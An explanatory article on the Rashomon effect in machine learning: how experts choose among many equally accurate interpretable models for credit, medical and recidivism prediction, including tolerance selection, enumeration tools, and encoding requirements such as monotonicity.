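# Choosing among equally accurate models with expert knowledge

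## Why accuracy alone cannot pick the model

A predictive model is a rule that predicts an outcome from the known facts of a case. A bank's model, for example, might estimate an applicant's risk of default from their credit history. Machine learning finds such rules by fitting them to past cases with known outcomes. On many data sets, a large number of quite different rules fit about equally well, so accuracy alone can't determine which one to use. Lenders, doctors and engineers often have a reason to prefer one, because they know things about the problem that aren't in the data. In recent years, researchers have built methods that let these experts inspect the accurate models and choose among them.

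### The Rashomon set

A training method searches a *model class*, such as all decision trees with at most ten endpoints, for the model with the lowest *loss*. The loss is a number that measures error on the training data, such as the share of cases the model gets wrong, and may include a penalty for complexity. Because a model can also fit chance patterns in its training data that will not recur, analysts keep some cases out of training and measure performance on this *held-out data*.

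The *Rashomon set* contains every model in the class whose loss is close to the lowest one:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here *F* is the model class, *L(f)* is the loss of model *f*, *f\** is the model with the lowest loss, and the *tolerance* ε is how much worse than the best a model may be and still count as equally good. If the best loss is 0.30 and the tolerance is 0.01, every model with a loss of at most 0.31 belongs to the set. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the set this way. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) instead measures from a reference model picked in advance, such as a flowchart an emergency room already uses. The size of the tolerance is a separate choice and determines how many models remain to choose from.

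The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) coined the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models with about the same error. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people who witnessed the same incident describe it very differently. In Breiman's simplest example, an analyst wants the best regression equation with five variables out of 30. There are about 140,000 possible combinations, and usually many of them come within 1% of the lowest error but differ in which variables appear to matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

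### Seven models of the same borrowers

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on data that the American credit-scoring company FICO released for a 2018 competition. The task is to predict who will default on a loan, using 23 features of each person's credit history.

They fitted seven kinds of model. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Random forests and boosted trees each combine many decision trees. Support vector machines (SVMs) draw a boundary between defaulters and the rest, straight with a linear kernel and curved with an RBF kernel. The remaining two were an eight-layer neural network and a two-layer additive risk model, which computes a score for each group of related features and combines the scores.

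| Kind of model | Test accuracy | Test AUC | Reliance on outside risk estimate | Reliance on recent credit inquiries | Reliance on share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | 0.738 ± 0.020 | 0.806 ± 0.025 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 ± 0.023 | 0.801 ± 0.028 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| SVM, RBF | 0.727 ± 0.023 | 0.799 ± 0.022 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
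| Boosted trees | 0.723 ± 0.024 | 0.789 ± 0.028 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Neural network | 0.722 ± 0.022 | 0.792 ± 0.026 | – | – | – |
| SVM, linear | 0.720 ± 0.029 | 0.795 ± 0.027 | – | – | – |
| Random forest | 0.697 ± 0.017 | 0.757 ± 0.017 | – | – | – |

AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The reliance columns, which cover only four of the models, use a ratio from Fisher and colleagues. The analyst shuffles one variable's values among the cases, so that it carries no information, and divides the model's loss after shuffling by its loss before. A value of 1.18 means the loss rises by 18%, and 1.00 means shuffling makes no difference.

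Six of the seven models have accuracies between 0.720 and 0.738, a range smaller than the variation from one test fold to the next. The random forest is less accurate, and a strict tolerance would exclude it. The models differ much more in how heavily they rely on each feature. Shuffling the share of revolving credit in use raises the loss of logistic regression by 23% but leaves the two-layer model's loss unchanged. Boosted trees depend mostly on the outside risk estimate, which logistic regression barely uses.

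These ratios describe the models and do not establish what causes default. Credit variables overlap, so one model can get from three minor variables the same information that another gets from one major variable. But a lender who has to tell an applicant why the bank refused a loan would give different reasons depending on the model. The choice of model can also change the decision. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) cites work by Marx and colleagues in which the classification of more than 10% of individuals depended on which good model the analyst picked.

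### When the choice matters

Under ideal conditions, the choice among equally accurate models would not affect performance. Statistical learning theory bounds the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its expected loss on new cases. A standard bound grows with √(*d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of training cases and *d* measures the complexity of the model class. The bound is the same for every member of the class, so two equally complex models with equal training loss have the same guarantee. As Rudin and colleagues point out, this reasoning assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, that the data need no repair, and that nobody has outside knowledge worth adding.

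Flawed data violate the second assumption, and held-out accuracy may not reveal the flaws, because the held-out cases usually come from the same source. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) describes a project that began in 2007 to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The records included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable data going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which produced models that power engineers could read. The engineers' comments helped the team find errors in the data and refine the problem, which improved accuracy, though Rudin gives no figures. In a better-known case from medicine, a pneumonia model predicted lower risk for patients with asthma.

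The first assumption can fail when conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. It has two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the average time *D* that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, so the early data can be used to estimate only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with *D* = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with *D* = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early counts equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak, while the second predicts about 4.5%.

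The same thing happens in large systems. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The team also built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, using mostly British patients. All did about equally well on held-out British patients, and their ranking there was only weakly correlated with their ranking on non-British patients (a rank correlation of 0.135).

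A third reason to care which model is chosen is that someone may have to check it. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, can require more than 130 inputs. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that typing errors in those inputs have influenced outcomes. A judge or defendant can recheck a five-line score by hand but has little chance of rechecking a secret formula with that many inputs.

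### Three kinds of model that people can read

Most work on expert choice uses three model classes. A *sparse decision tree* is a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. An invented example:

> Has the applicant missed a payment in the past year? If yes, predict default. If no, is more than 80% of the credit limit in use? If yes, predict default; if no, predict repayment.

An *additive model*, or generalized additive model (GAM), adds up one separate contribution for each input. The curve that gives an input's contribution at each of its values is its *shape function*, written *f* below. Another invented example:

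> Score = −1.0 + *f*₁(years of credit history) + *f*₂(share of credit in use)
>
> *f*₁ is 0.6 below three years and 0 above; *f*₂ is 0.9 above 80% and 0 below.

An applicant with two years of history and 90% of their credit in use scores 0.5, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−score) converts into a 62% risk. In a plain linear model, the score changes at a constant rate with each input, but a shape function can curve. Rudin gives the example of reoffending, where the risk should fall with age and then level off.

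A *risk score* is a short list of whole-number points. Doctors use one called CHADS₂ to estimate stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat:

A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, age 75 or over, and diabetes, and two points for a past stroke. A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and a past stroke scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

Even small models can be about equally accurate and still give the same patient different risks. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents two scores for the risk that a breast lesion is malignant, with test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859. One subtracts two points for an oval shape, while the other ignores oval shapes and adds a point for patients aged 45 or older. For a 50-year-old with an oval lesion and none of the other signs used in the scores, the first gives a risk of 22.8% and the second 34.6%. A radiologist may well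 have a view on which is right.

Breiman thought that readable models were generally less accurate, and his own tests suggested the same. On a letter-recognition task, single trees got 12.4% of cases wrong and random forests 3.4%. Rudin and colleagues argue that this loss can usually be avoided when the Rashomon set is large. If every complex model is within a small distance δ of a simple one, as short trees approximate deeper ones, then every ball of radius δ inside the Rashomon set contains at least one simple model. The set therefore contains at least as many simple, accurate models as non-overlapping balls that fit inside it.

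Noise in the data tends to enlarge the set of models that are about equally accurate. When identical inputs can lead to different outcomes, as with loan defaults, complex models overfit, so analysts turn to simpler classes of model, in which a larger fraction of the models comes close to the best. The FICO data are consistent with this explanation. A tree with seven endpoints reached about 72% accuracy and an additive model with 11 features reached 72.3%, although the competition's organisers had assumed that accurate, readable models did not exist for these data.

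Breiman's results only partly fit the idea that simple models match complex ones on noisy data. On diabetes data, which one would expect to be noisy, his trees did almost as well as the forests (25.3% error against 24.2%). But on a glass-identification task with similar error rates, they did much worse (30.4% against 22.0%). Rudin replies that his trees came from CART, a 1984 method that picks splits by rules of thumb rather than searching for the best whole tree. She also accepts that complex neural networks dominate in vision and language, where the right answer is rarely a matter of chance.

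### Computing the good models first

Experts can see the flaws in a readable model, but fixing them is slow. A standard algorithm returns one model. The expert objects, say, that the predicted risk falls as missed payments rise. An analyst then has to turn the objection into mathematics, change the training problem and run it again. The new model fixes that fault but shows another. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, call this delay the *interaction bottleneck*. They add that experts often cannot fully state their requirements beforehand, so a longer first interview would not remove the delay. They rely on their own experience of such projects and did not time the process.

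They, like Rudin and colleagues, propose reversing the order of work. The computer first finds all the good models in a readable class, and the expert then chooses among them. If the expert objects to the risk falling as missed payments rise, a program searches the stored models and keeps those in which it never does, without retraining. If no model remains and the list was complete, then no model in that class meets the requirement within the tolerance.

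In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) listed every model in the Rashomon set, the first time this had been done for a class of this complexity. Methods for additive models and risk scores followed, but they approximate or sample the set. Rudin and colleagues report that all three methods finish within minutes on most problems of reasonable size. But Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, describe the memory and time needed for trees as immense, and offer a much faster approximation that regularly recovers almost all of the set. According to *CASHomon Sets* (2026), efficient methods do not yet exist outside a few model classes.

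### The case for fixing the objective

D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, argues that the Rashomon effect can be resolved only by engaging more deeply with how the training problem is set up. He calls for more precise requirements, well-motivated constraints and better data collection. Breiman had suggested averaging the equally accurate models as a partial fix, but D'Amour finds this inadequate because an average that includes bad models can do worse under changed conditions than one well-chosen model.

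In this approach the expert's knowledge goes into the objective before training. *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives the general form:

$$\min_{f \in F} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) + C \cdot \text{Penalty}(f) \quad \text{subject to Constraint}(f)$$

Here the *z*ᵢ are the *n* training cases. The penalty counts against models with unwanted properties, the constant *C* sets how heavily, and the constraint rules some models out.

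There is evidence that adding requirements beyond accuracy need not make a model less accurate. D'Amour and colleagues studied a neural network that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. It used the time of day and the pattern of laboratory orders as clues, and both can change with a hospital's routines. In a preliminary test, they removed the timestamps and retrained the network, and its performance on held-out data was identical. Parikh also gives a reason to want better data. Collecting more cases of the same kind shrinks the part of the Rashomon set that comes from small samples, but it cannot separate models that differ over something nobody measured.

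Much of the disagreement depends on whether experts know their requirements before they see a model. A doctor who can say at the start that the model must not use the time of day needs one extra training run. This works even for a neural network whose accurate versions nobody could list. If the doctor objects only after seeing how the model uses the time of day, that objection requires a full round of retraining, and so does each later one.

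## Deciding which models count as equally accurate

An expert can choose only from the models that an analyst offers. To assemble them, the analyst must choose the model class, the performance measure, the data used to compute it, and how much difference in performance to tolerate. Any of these decisions can exclude the model the expert would have wanted, usually before the expert has seen any candidates.

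### Model class, metric and data

A model can be among the best of its kind and still be less accurate than models of other kinds. *CASHomon Sets* compares sparse trees with boosted trees, neural networks, support vector machines and linear models, and keeps every model whose error is within 5% of the best model's, whatever its kind. No optimised sparse tree qualified on data about breast cancer and car ratings, but every kind had models that qualified on the COMPAS data, which record whether defendants reoffended. Someone who needs a readable model may still want to compare trees only with trees, but should first find out how much less accurate the best tree is than the best model overall.

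The class also depends on details that are easy to overlook. The programs that list trees accept only yes-or-no inputs, so an analyst first has to turn age into questions such as "60 or over?". If the analyst leaves out "45 or over?", no tree in the set can use that question. Limiting the depth of the trees also excludes models.

The choice of metric matters most when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Xin and colleagues give an example in which the best tree by accuracy, after the penalty for size, had no splits and made the same prediction for everyone. The best tree by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative ones, had six endpoints. They also proved that a list of trees chosen by accuracy contains every good tree by balanced accuracy, provided the list's error threshold is high enough. If *q* is the share of the larger group,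 a tree's overall error is at most 2*q* times its balanced error. With 80% negative cases, a list meant to capture every tree with a balanced error of up to 0.25 must therefore include trees with an overall error of up to 0.40. Predicting "negative" for everyone has an error of only 0.20, so that list will contain a great many useless trees.

An analyst who cares about two metrics can instead keep the models that do well on both. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, built a tool for this and tested it on AutoGluon and H2O, two AutoML packages, which train and tune many kinds of model automatically. AutoGluon's best model was more accurate than H2O's on 24 of 28 data sets, but H2O's found a larger share of the positive cases on 25 of the 28.

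The set of equally accurate models also depends on which data are used to measure accuracy. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) defines the set by loss on the training data, as do the programs that list trees. These programs also add a penalty for each endpoint, partly to exclude trees that fit chance patterns. *CASHomon Sets* uses cross-validation, which repeatedly trains each model on nine tenths of the data and tests it on the remaining tenth. This gives a fairer estimate of performance on new cases, but each candidate must be trained many times.

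The tolerance can be absolute, as in the definition of the Rashomon set given earlier, or relative to the best loss. A relative tolerance of 5% allows 1.5 percentage points of extra loss when the best loss is 0.30 but only 0.1 points when it is 0.02. If the loss includes a penalty for size, the tolerance applies to error and size combined. Suppose the best tree has seven endpoints and gets 28% of cases wrong. With a penalty of 0.01 per endpoint, its loss is 0.35, and a relative tolerance of 3% sets the limit at 0.3605. Another tree with seven endpoints can then get 29% of cases wrong, while a tree with three endpoints can get 33% wrong, so a model "within 3% of the best" can be five percentage points less accurate.

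### What a wider tolerance buys and costs

A wider tolerance makes it more likely that some model meets the expert's requirements, and the number of candidates rises very fast. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) gives this number as *B*^*N* for *N* yes-or-no decisions, where *B* is 1 at zero tolerance and approaches 2 at a large one. With 100 decisions, raising *B* from 1.1 to 1.2 increases the set from about 14,000 models to about 83 million. The paper advises companies looking for a less discriminatory model to choose the highest tolerance they can and be comfortable with a model that uses all of it, especially if they search by random sampling. Most models in a set that grows this quickly lie close to the limit, so a random search will usually find one there.

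Too large a tolerance lets worse models into the set. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) reports an example in which the models' average test accuracy rose until the tolerance reached 0.016 and then fell. The paper suggests splitting the training data in two, fitting models on one part and using the other to choose the tolerance. A large tolerance can also produce too many models to store in memory. On the COMPAS data, Xin and colleagues got 10¹² trees, too many to store, with a tolerance of 15% and a light penalty.

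Having more models to choose from also makes abuse easier. A lender could pick whichever accurate model gives the most convenient reasons for its refusals, which researchers call x-hacking. Woźnica and colleagues measured how far near-best models agreed on which features matter, at tolerances from 1% to 25%. At small tolerances, AutoGluon's models mostly agreed, but H2O's often did not. Disagreement increased with the tolerance in both packages.

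### How small a difference the data can show

Test data can't reveal very small differences between models. Suppose a model gets 72% of 1,000 test cases right. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that figure, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{1000}} \approx 0.014,$$

or 1.4 percentage points. The model's true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 69% to 75%.

A comparison between two models can be more precise, because both face the same cases. Say that both are 72% accurate and that they disagree on 10% of cases. Where they agree, they are right or wrong together, so those cases don't affect the difference. On each of the 100 disputed cases exactly one of them is right. The standard error of the difference is

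$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{1000}} = 0.01,$$

or 1 point. The gap has to reach about 2 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, which means one model winning about 60 of the 100 disputed cases. For two models that disagree on only 2% of cases, a gap of 0.9 points is enough.

With this test set, a tolerance of half a point would exclude many models whose lower scores may be due to chance. A tolerance of about 2 points would keep most of the models that the data cannot distinguish from the best one. This figure is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so with 10,000 cases it would be about 0.6 points. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) recommends the same approach of taking the tolerance from the upper end of a confidence interval around the best loss.

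Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, applied this idea to medical images and criticised the common habit of fixing the tolerance at 1%. For each combination of data set and network design, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. They then asked how high a network's error could be before its 95% confidence interval stopped overlapping with that of the best. The results for one design, ResNet50, show how much depends on the number of test images:

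| Images | Test images | Lowest error | Error at which the intervals separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 156 | 9.6% | 21.8% |
| Retinal scans | 1,000 | 9.1% | 13.1% |
| Blood cells | 3,421 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Abdominal CT | 8,825 | 5.2% | 6.2% |

By this standard, nearly all the networks counted as equal to the best. But requiring the intervals to separate is a very cautious test, as Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge. In the example with 72% accuracy, it would count models as equally accurate even if they were almost 6 points apart, while the comparison on shared cases allows a gap of 2 points.

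They also ran McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one model is right and the other is wrong. For one design on the retinal scans, only 8 of the other 49 networks remained indistinguishable from the best. Part of that drop comes from comparing them with the top-scoring network, which owes some of its score to luck. 25 of 49 were indistinguishable from a network picked in advance.

Two models can differ in accuracy even when a test fails to detect the difference. A hospital should not treat error rates of 10% and 21% as the same just because it has only 156 test images. Sampling error determines the smallest tolerance worth using, and the largest should depend on how much accuracy the user would give up for a model that meets the requirements. If sampling error requires a larger tolerance than the user would accept, the analyst needs more test cases.

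The programs that list trees apply the tolerance to training loss, so an analyst cannot enter "2 points of test accuracy". The analyst can instead list a somewhat wider set and then drop the trees whose accuracy on held-out data is too far below the best, though testing many trees on the same cases favours those that do well by chance.

### Complete and nearly complete lists of trees

TreeFARMS, a program by Xin and colleagues, lists every tree in the set. It first finds the best tree and calculates the limit on the loss. It then builds trees one question at a time, and for each unfinished tree it calculates the loss the tree would have if its unfinished branches made as few errors as possible. If that loss exceeds the limit, the program discards the tree and every tree that could grow from it. It never discards a tree that could have qualified, so the list is complete.

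Simpler methods find very few of the trees in the set. On the Monk2 benchmark, with a tolerance of 10%, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds. A Bayesian sampling method found 488 different trees in the same time, and other methods, such as random forests, found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these simpler methods were not good enough for the set.

TreeFARMS needs the user to set a tolerance in advance, and a poor guess can produce either a handful of trees or billions. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) removed the need to guess with a program, SORTD, that lists trees from best to worst, so the user can ask for the best 10,000 and stop. SORTD keeps a ranked list of subtrees for each side of a question and combines them in order of total loss. If the two best subtrees on the left add 0.10 and 0.40 to the loss,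 and the two best on the right add 0.10 and 0.32, the first three combinations have losses of 0.20, 0.42 and 0.50. Wherever the user stops, the list contains every tree with a lower loss than the last one listed.

Arslan and colleagues tested SORTD on 30 data sets, with lists of up to a million trees. SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and produced most lists in under 10 seconds. Short lists were usually enough to identify the most important features. On 26 of 29 data sets, the best 100 trees gave nearly the same top five features as the best 10,000. Short lists were less reliable for ranking all the features, and the two rankings agreed closely on only 17 data sets.

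PRAXIS, by Heile and colleagues, runs faster by giving up the guarantee of finding every qualifying tree. Before it explores a question, it uses a quick method to build a reasonable tree below it, and it skips the question if that tree exceeds the limit. Every tree it returns is within the limit, but it can miss some that qualify because the quick method may fail to find a better tree. On 22 data sets where a complete list was available for comparison, PRAXIS recovered at least 98% of the trees on average, and often all of them.

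Heile and colleagues also timed the three programs on trees up to five questions deep, with a tolerance of 3%. A dash means that the program did not finish within 90 hours or 200 GB of memory:

| Data set | Cases | Yes-or-no inputs | PRAXIS | SORTD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 s | 7 s | 65 s |
| Taxi | 1,224,158 | 27 | 1.2 s | 6 min | 12.5 s |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.8 s | 11 min | 9 min |
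| Bank | 45,211 | 97 | 2.4 s | 30 min | – |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 s | 34 h | – |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 min | – | – |

SORTD's advantage over TreeFARMS is less consistent here than in the SORTD paper's tests. SORTD was slower on the taxi and diabetes data, which have many cases and few inputs, although it could handle problems on which TreeFARMS failed. Making a complete list is often practical with a few dozen inputs, but it can take more than a day with hundreds. No complete list exists for data such as Higgs, so nobody knows what share of the trees PRAXIS finds there.

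### Ellipsoids, pools and samples

An additive model has numerical weights that can vary continuously, so its Rashomon set is infinite and no program can list it. Researchers approximate the set with an ellipsoid around the best weights. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) discusses the tradeoff in choosing the ellipsoid's size. If it is too small, it covers only part of the set, and if it is too large, it includes models that are not accurate enough. Any model from an ellipsoid that lies wholly inside the set is accurate enough, but a search can show that no suitable model exists only if the ellipsoid encloses the whole set.

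For risk scores, FasterRisk, by Liu and colleagues, produces a pool of candidates within minutes. It starts from one good model, swaps one of its features for another, refits the weights and rounds them to whole numbers. The pool therefore contains only models similar to the first, and excludes any score that differs from it in three features, however accurate that score is.

FasterRisk usually accepts models whose logistic loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, is up to 30% higher than the best model's. This tolerance can be wide enough to admit a model that gives every patient a 50% risk. Such a model has an average loss of 0.69, and the limit is 0.70 if the best model's average loss is 0.54. The scores in the published examples are much better than such a model, but anyone who uses the pool should check the accuracy of each score.

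Other methods sample from several model classes at once. *CASHomon Sets* starts with 8,000 possible settings for each learning method, trains models with some of them, and uses the results to predict which others would also fall within the tolerance. On the COMPAS data, this produced 178 boosted-tree models, 66 neural networks and 33 ordinary decision trees, along with a few of each other kind. An expert can see from the sample how much the choice of class matters. For example, one yes-or-no input, whether a defendant had no prior offences, had either almost no importance or nearly the highest importance in most of the sparse trees that TreeFARMS found, but moderate importance in most models from the wider sample.

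Using AutoML packages takes less extra work, since they already train many models and rank them on a leaderboard. But they search for accurate models rather than varied ones. Woźnica and colleagues found that AutoGluon produced larger sets than H2O, but many of its models made similar predictions. They had capped H2O at 20 models per run because it ran out of memory.

A small sample of models can still be varied if the sampling method aims for variety. Li, Barnard and Deng (2026), in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, look for good models that rely on different features. Their sampler used up to about 100 times fewer models than TreeFARMS and covered at least as wide a range of explanations.

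### When no candidate meets the requirement

The source of the candidate models matters only when the search finds none that meets the expert's requirement. If it finds one, the analyst can check that model's accuracy directly.

The TreeFARMS list is complete, so if an expert wants a tree that doesn't use age and no tree on the list qualifies, then no such tree exists in that class at that tolerance. The expert's remaining options are to accept a less accurate tree, consider another class or give up the requirement. This result holds only for the chosen inputs, depth limit, penalty and training data, so a new cut-off for blood pressure, for example, could make such a tree possible. With SORTD, the result holds for every tree with a lower loss than the last one listed, and the user can let the program continue to cover more trees.

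If no model in a sample meets a requirement, a suitable model may still exist outside the sample. Suppose an analyst draws 10,000 trees at random from the 10¹² in the COMPAS example, and none meets the requirement. The analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of the trees in the set would meet it, but that could still be almost 300 million trees. Even this weak conclusion requires every tree to have the same chance of selection. TreeFARMS makes this possible, but a FasterRisk pool or an AutoML leaderboard does not.

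PRAXIS falls in between. When it recovers 99% or more of the trees, an empty search is good evidence that suitable trees are rare or absent. However, the trees it misses contain a question that the quick method rated as unpromising, perhaps because the question becomes useful only in combination with later ones. If the expert's requirement calls for such a tree, it may be among those missed. The analyst can run PRAXIS again with a higher limit to recover more of the missed trees, or use SORTD if the data are small enough.

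## Writing expert knowledge as requirements and training to meet them

A program can check a model against a requirement only if the requirement is defined exactly. "Risk should go up with prior offences" is too loose. It leaves open whether the risk may stay level between one offence and two, and whether the rule applies to every defendant or only on average, and the answers determine which models pass.

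### Exact definitions

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, call a model *f* monotone in input *j* if raising that input, with all other inputs held fixed, never lowers the prediction:

$$x_j \le x_j' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_1,\dots,x_j,\dots,x_d) \le f(x_1,\dots,x_j',\dots,x_d)$$

If the prediction must instead never rise, the second inequality is reversed. The definition allows the prediction to stay constant, so a model that ignores prior offences also satisfies it. An expert who wants prior offences to affect the prediction must also require the model to use them.

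Other common requirements have definitions that are just as short:

| Requirement | Exact condition |
|---|---|
| Monotone over a range | The condition above holds for all cases in the range, such as people under 25 |
| Input excluded | Changing this input alone never changes the prediction |
| Input required | Changing this input alone changes the prediction in at least one case |
| Limit on size | The tree has at most *k* endpoints, or the score gives points for at most *k* inputs |
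| Smooth curve | Neighbouring steps of a shape function differ by at most *c* |
| Bound on group differences | The error rates of any two groups differ by at most *c* |

An expert can describe a U-shaped risk by splitting the input into two ranges. For body temperature, the risk must not rise as the temperature climbs towards normal, and must not fall as the temperature climbs above normal. Excluding an input does not remove information that other inputs share with it. For example, a model without age can still use the number of years since a first arrest.

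For group differences, Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, use two error rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the model flagged as likely to. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it missed. Their measure is the larger of the two gaps between the worst-treated and best-treated groups:

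$$\Delta = \max\left\{\max_G \text{FPR}_G - \min_G \text{FPR}_G,\;\; \max_G \text{FNR}_G - \min_G \text{FNR}_G\right\}$$

A program can check whether a model is monotone from its tree or list of points alone, and the result holds for every possible case. Error rates depend on the cases used to measure them, so a model that meets an error bound on one data set can violate it on another.

Some requirements supply information that the data lack. *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2025) concerns a score that sorts hospital patients into low, medium and high risk of falling. Patients who fell clearly belong in the high group, and those who did not fall despite having no special precautions belong in the low group. If a patient had precautions and did not fall, nobody knows whether the precautions prevented a fall, so the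 medium group has no reliable examples. Minimising errors alone could shrink that group to nothing. The team therefore required a minimum gap between the two cut-offs that bound it, which an analyst can copy from the tool already in use.

### Firm requirements and preferences

In the training objective given earlier, a firm requirement is a constraint and a preference is a penalty. The same wish can take either form. Nurses accept a revised score more readily if it resembles the old one, so Ganjkhanloo and colleagues give two ways to limit the changes. If β*ⱼ* is the number of points for item *j* and β*ⱼ*⁰ the number in the old score, the analyst can set a limit or add a penalty to the loss:

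$$|\beta_j - \beta_j^0| \le \Delta_j \qquad \text{or} \qquad \rho \sum_j |\beta_j - \beta_j^0|$$

With a limit of 2, an item now worth 5 points must stay between 3 and 7, regardless of the data. With a penalty of ρ = 0.001, the item can move by any amount, but a move of 3 points has to reduce the loss by more than 0.003. A limit suits a rule that nobody may break, such as a legal one, while a penalty suits a preference that the expert would give up for a large enough gain in accuracy.

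Experts can state some requirements before they see any model. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, used economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data to decide in advance which way some inputs in credit data could move the predicted risk of default. More debt relative to income must not lower the risk, and a higher credit score must not raise it. He left inputs with unclear effects unconstrained, and recommends doing the same with age, whose effect is often U-shaped.

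Other requirements come up only when a model breaks them. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, trained a model that gave patients with a Glasgow Coma Score of 3, the lowest level of consciousness, a lower risk of death than patients with a score of 6. This pattern was in the training data, but it contradicts medical knowledge. A doctor listing requirements could easily leave out the rule that a lower score should mean a higher risk, because it seems too obvious to mention.

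### Checking a tree by hand

Here is an invented tree with four endpoints that predicts the risk of reoffending:

For people under 25, the risk is 62% with three or more prior offences and 41% with fewer. For people 25 or over, it is 28% with three or more prior offences and 35% with fewer.

To check whether the tree is monotone in prior offences, we compare people who differ only in their prior offences. Four endpoints make six pairs. Four of these pairs combine an endpoint for under-25s with one for older people, and nobody can move between those by committing an offence, so we can ignore them. That leaves two comparisons:

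- Under 25, the risk goes from 41% to 62% as offences increase, which meets the requirement.
- At 25 or over, the risk goes from 35% to 28%, which violates it.

The tree is therefore monotone for people under 25 but not overall. The same check works for larger trees. Two endpoints need comparing only if the same values of the other inputs can lead to both, and the endpoint with more offences must then have a prediction at least as high. A tree with 30 endpoints has 435 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly.

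A chart of average predictions would not show the violation. If half the people are under 25, the average risk rises from 38% to 45% with three or more offences, because the increase among the young outweighs the fall among the rest. Koklev also plots separate curves for a sample of individuals, which would show the violation.

The result also depends on which output the expert cares about. If the court sees only "likely" or "unlikely" to reoffend, with a cut-off at 50%, the tree labels all older people "unlikely" and passes.

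Chance could explain the violation. Suppose that 105 of the 300 older people with few offences reoffended, and 28 of the 100 with many. The standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so a gap of 7 points is weak evidence that the risk really falls as offences increase. Merging the two endpoints gives all 400 people a risk of 133/400, or 33%, and the tree then meets the requirement with almost no loss of accuracy.

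### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression applies this kind of merging systematically. It is the standard way to fit a monotone curve to one ordered input. If group *i* has *nᵢ* people and an observed rate *mᵢ*, the method finds the values *gᵢ* that solve

$$\min_{g_1 \le g_2 \le \dots \le g_k} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i (m_i - g_i)^2$$

The procedure goes through the groups in order. Whenever a group's rate is lower than the one before it, the procedure merges the two and gives both their weighted average. It then checks whether the merged value is lower than the one before that, and merges again if so. An invented example with 500 people:

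| Prior offences | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Observed rate | 20% | 32% | 26% | 24% | 50% |
| After the first merge | 20% | 29% | 29% | 24% | 50% |
| After the second merge | 20% | 28% | 28% | 28% | 50% |

The rate falls from 32% for one offence to 26% for two, so those groups merge at 29%. The next group's rate is lower still, at 24%, so it merges with them. All three groups then get 28%, and the curve no longer falls anywhere.

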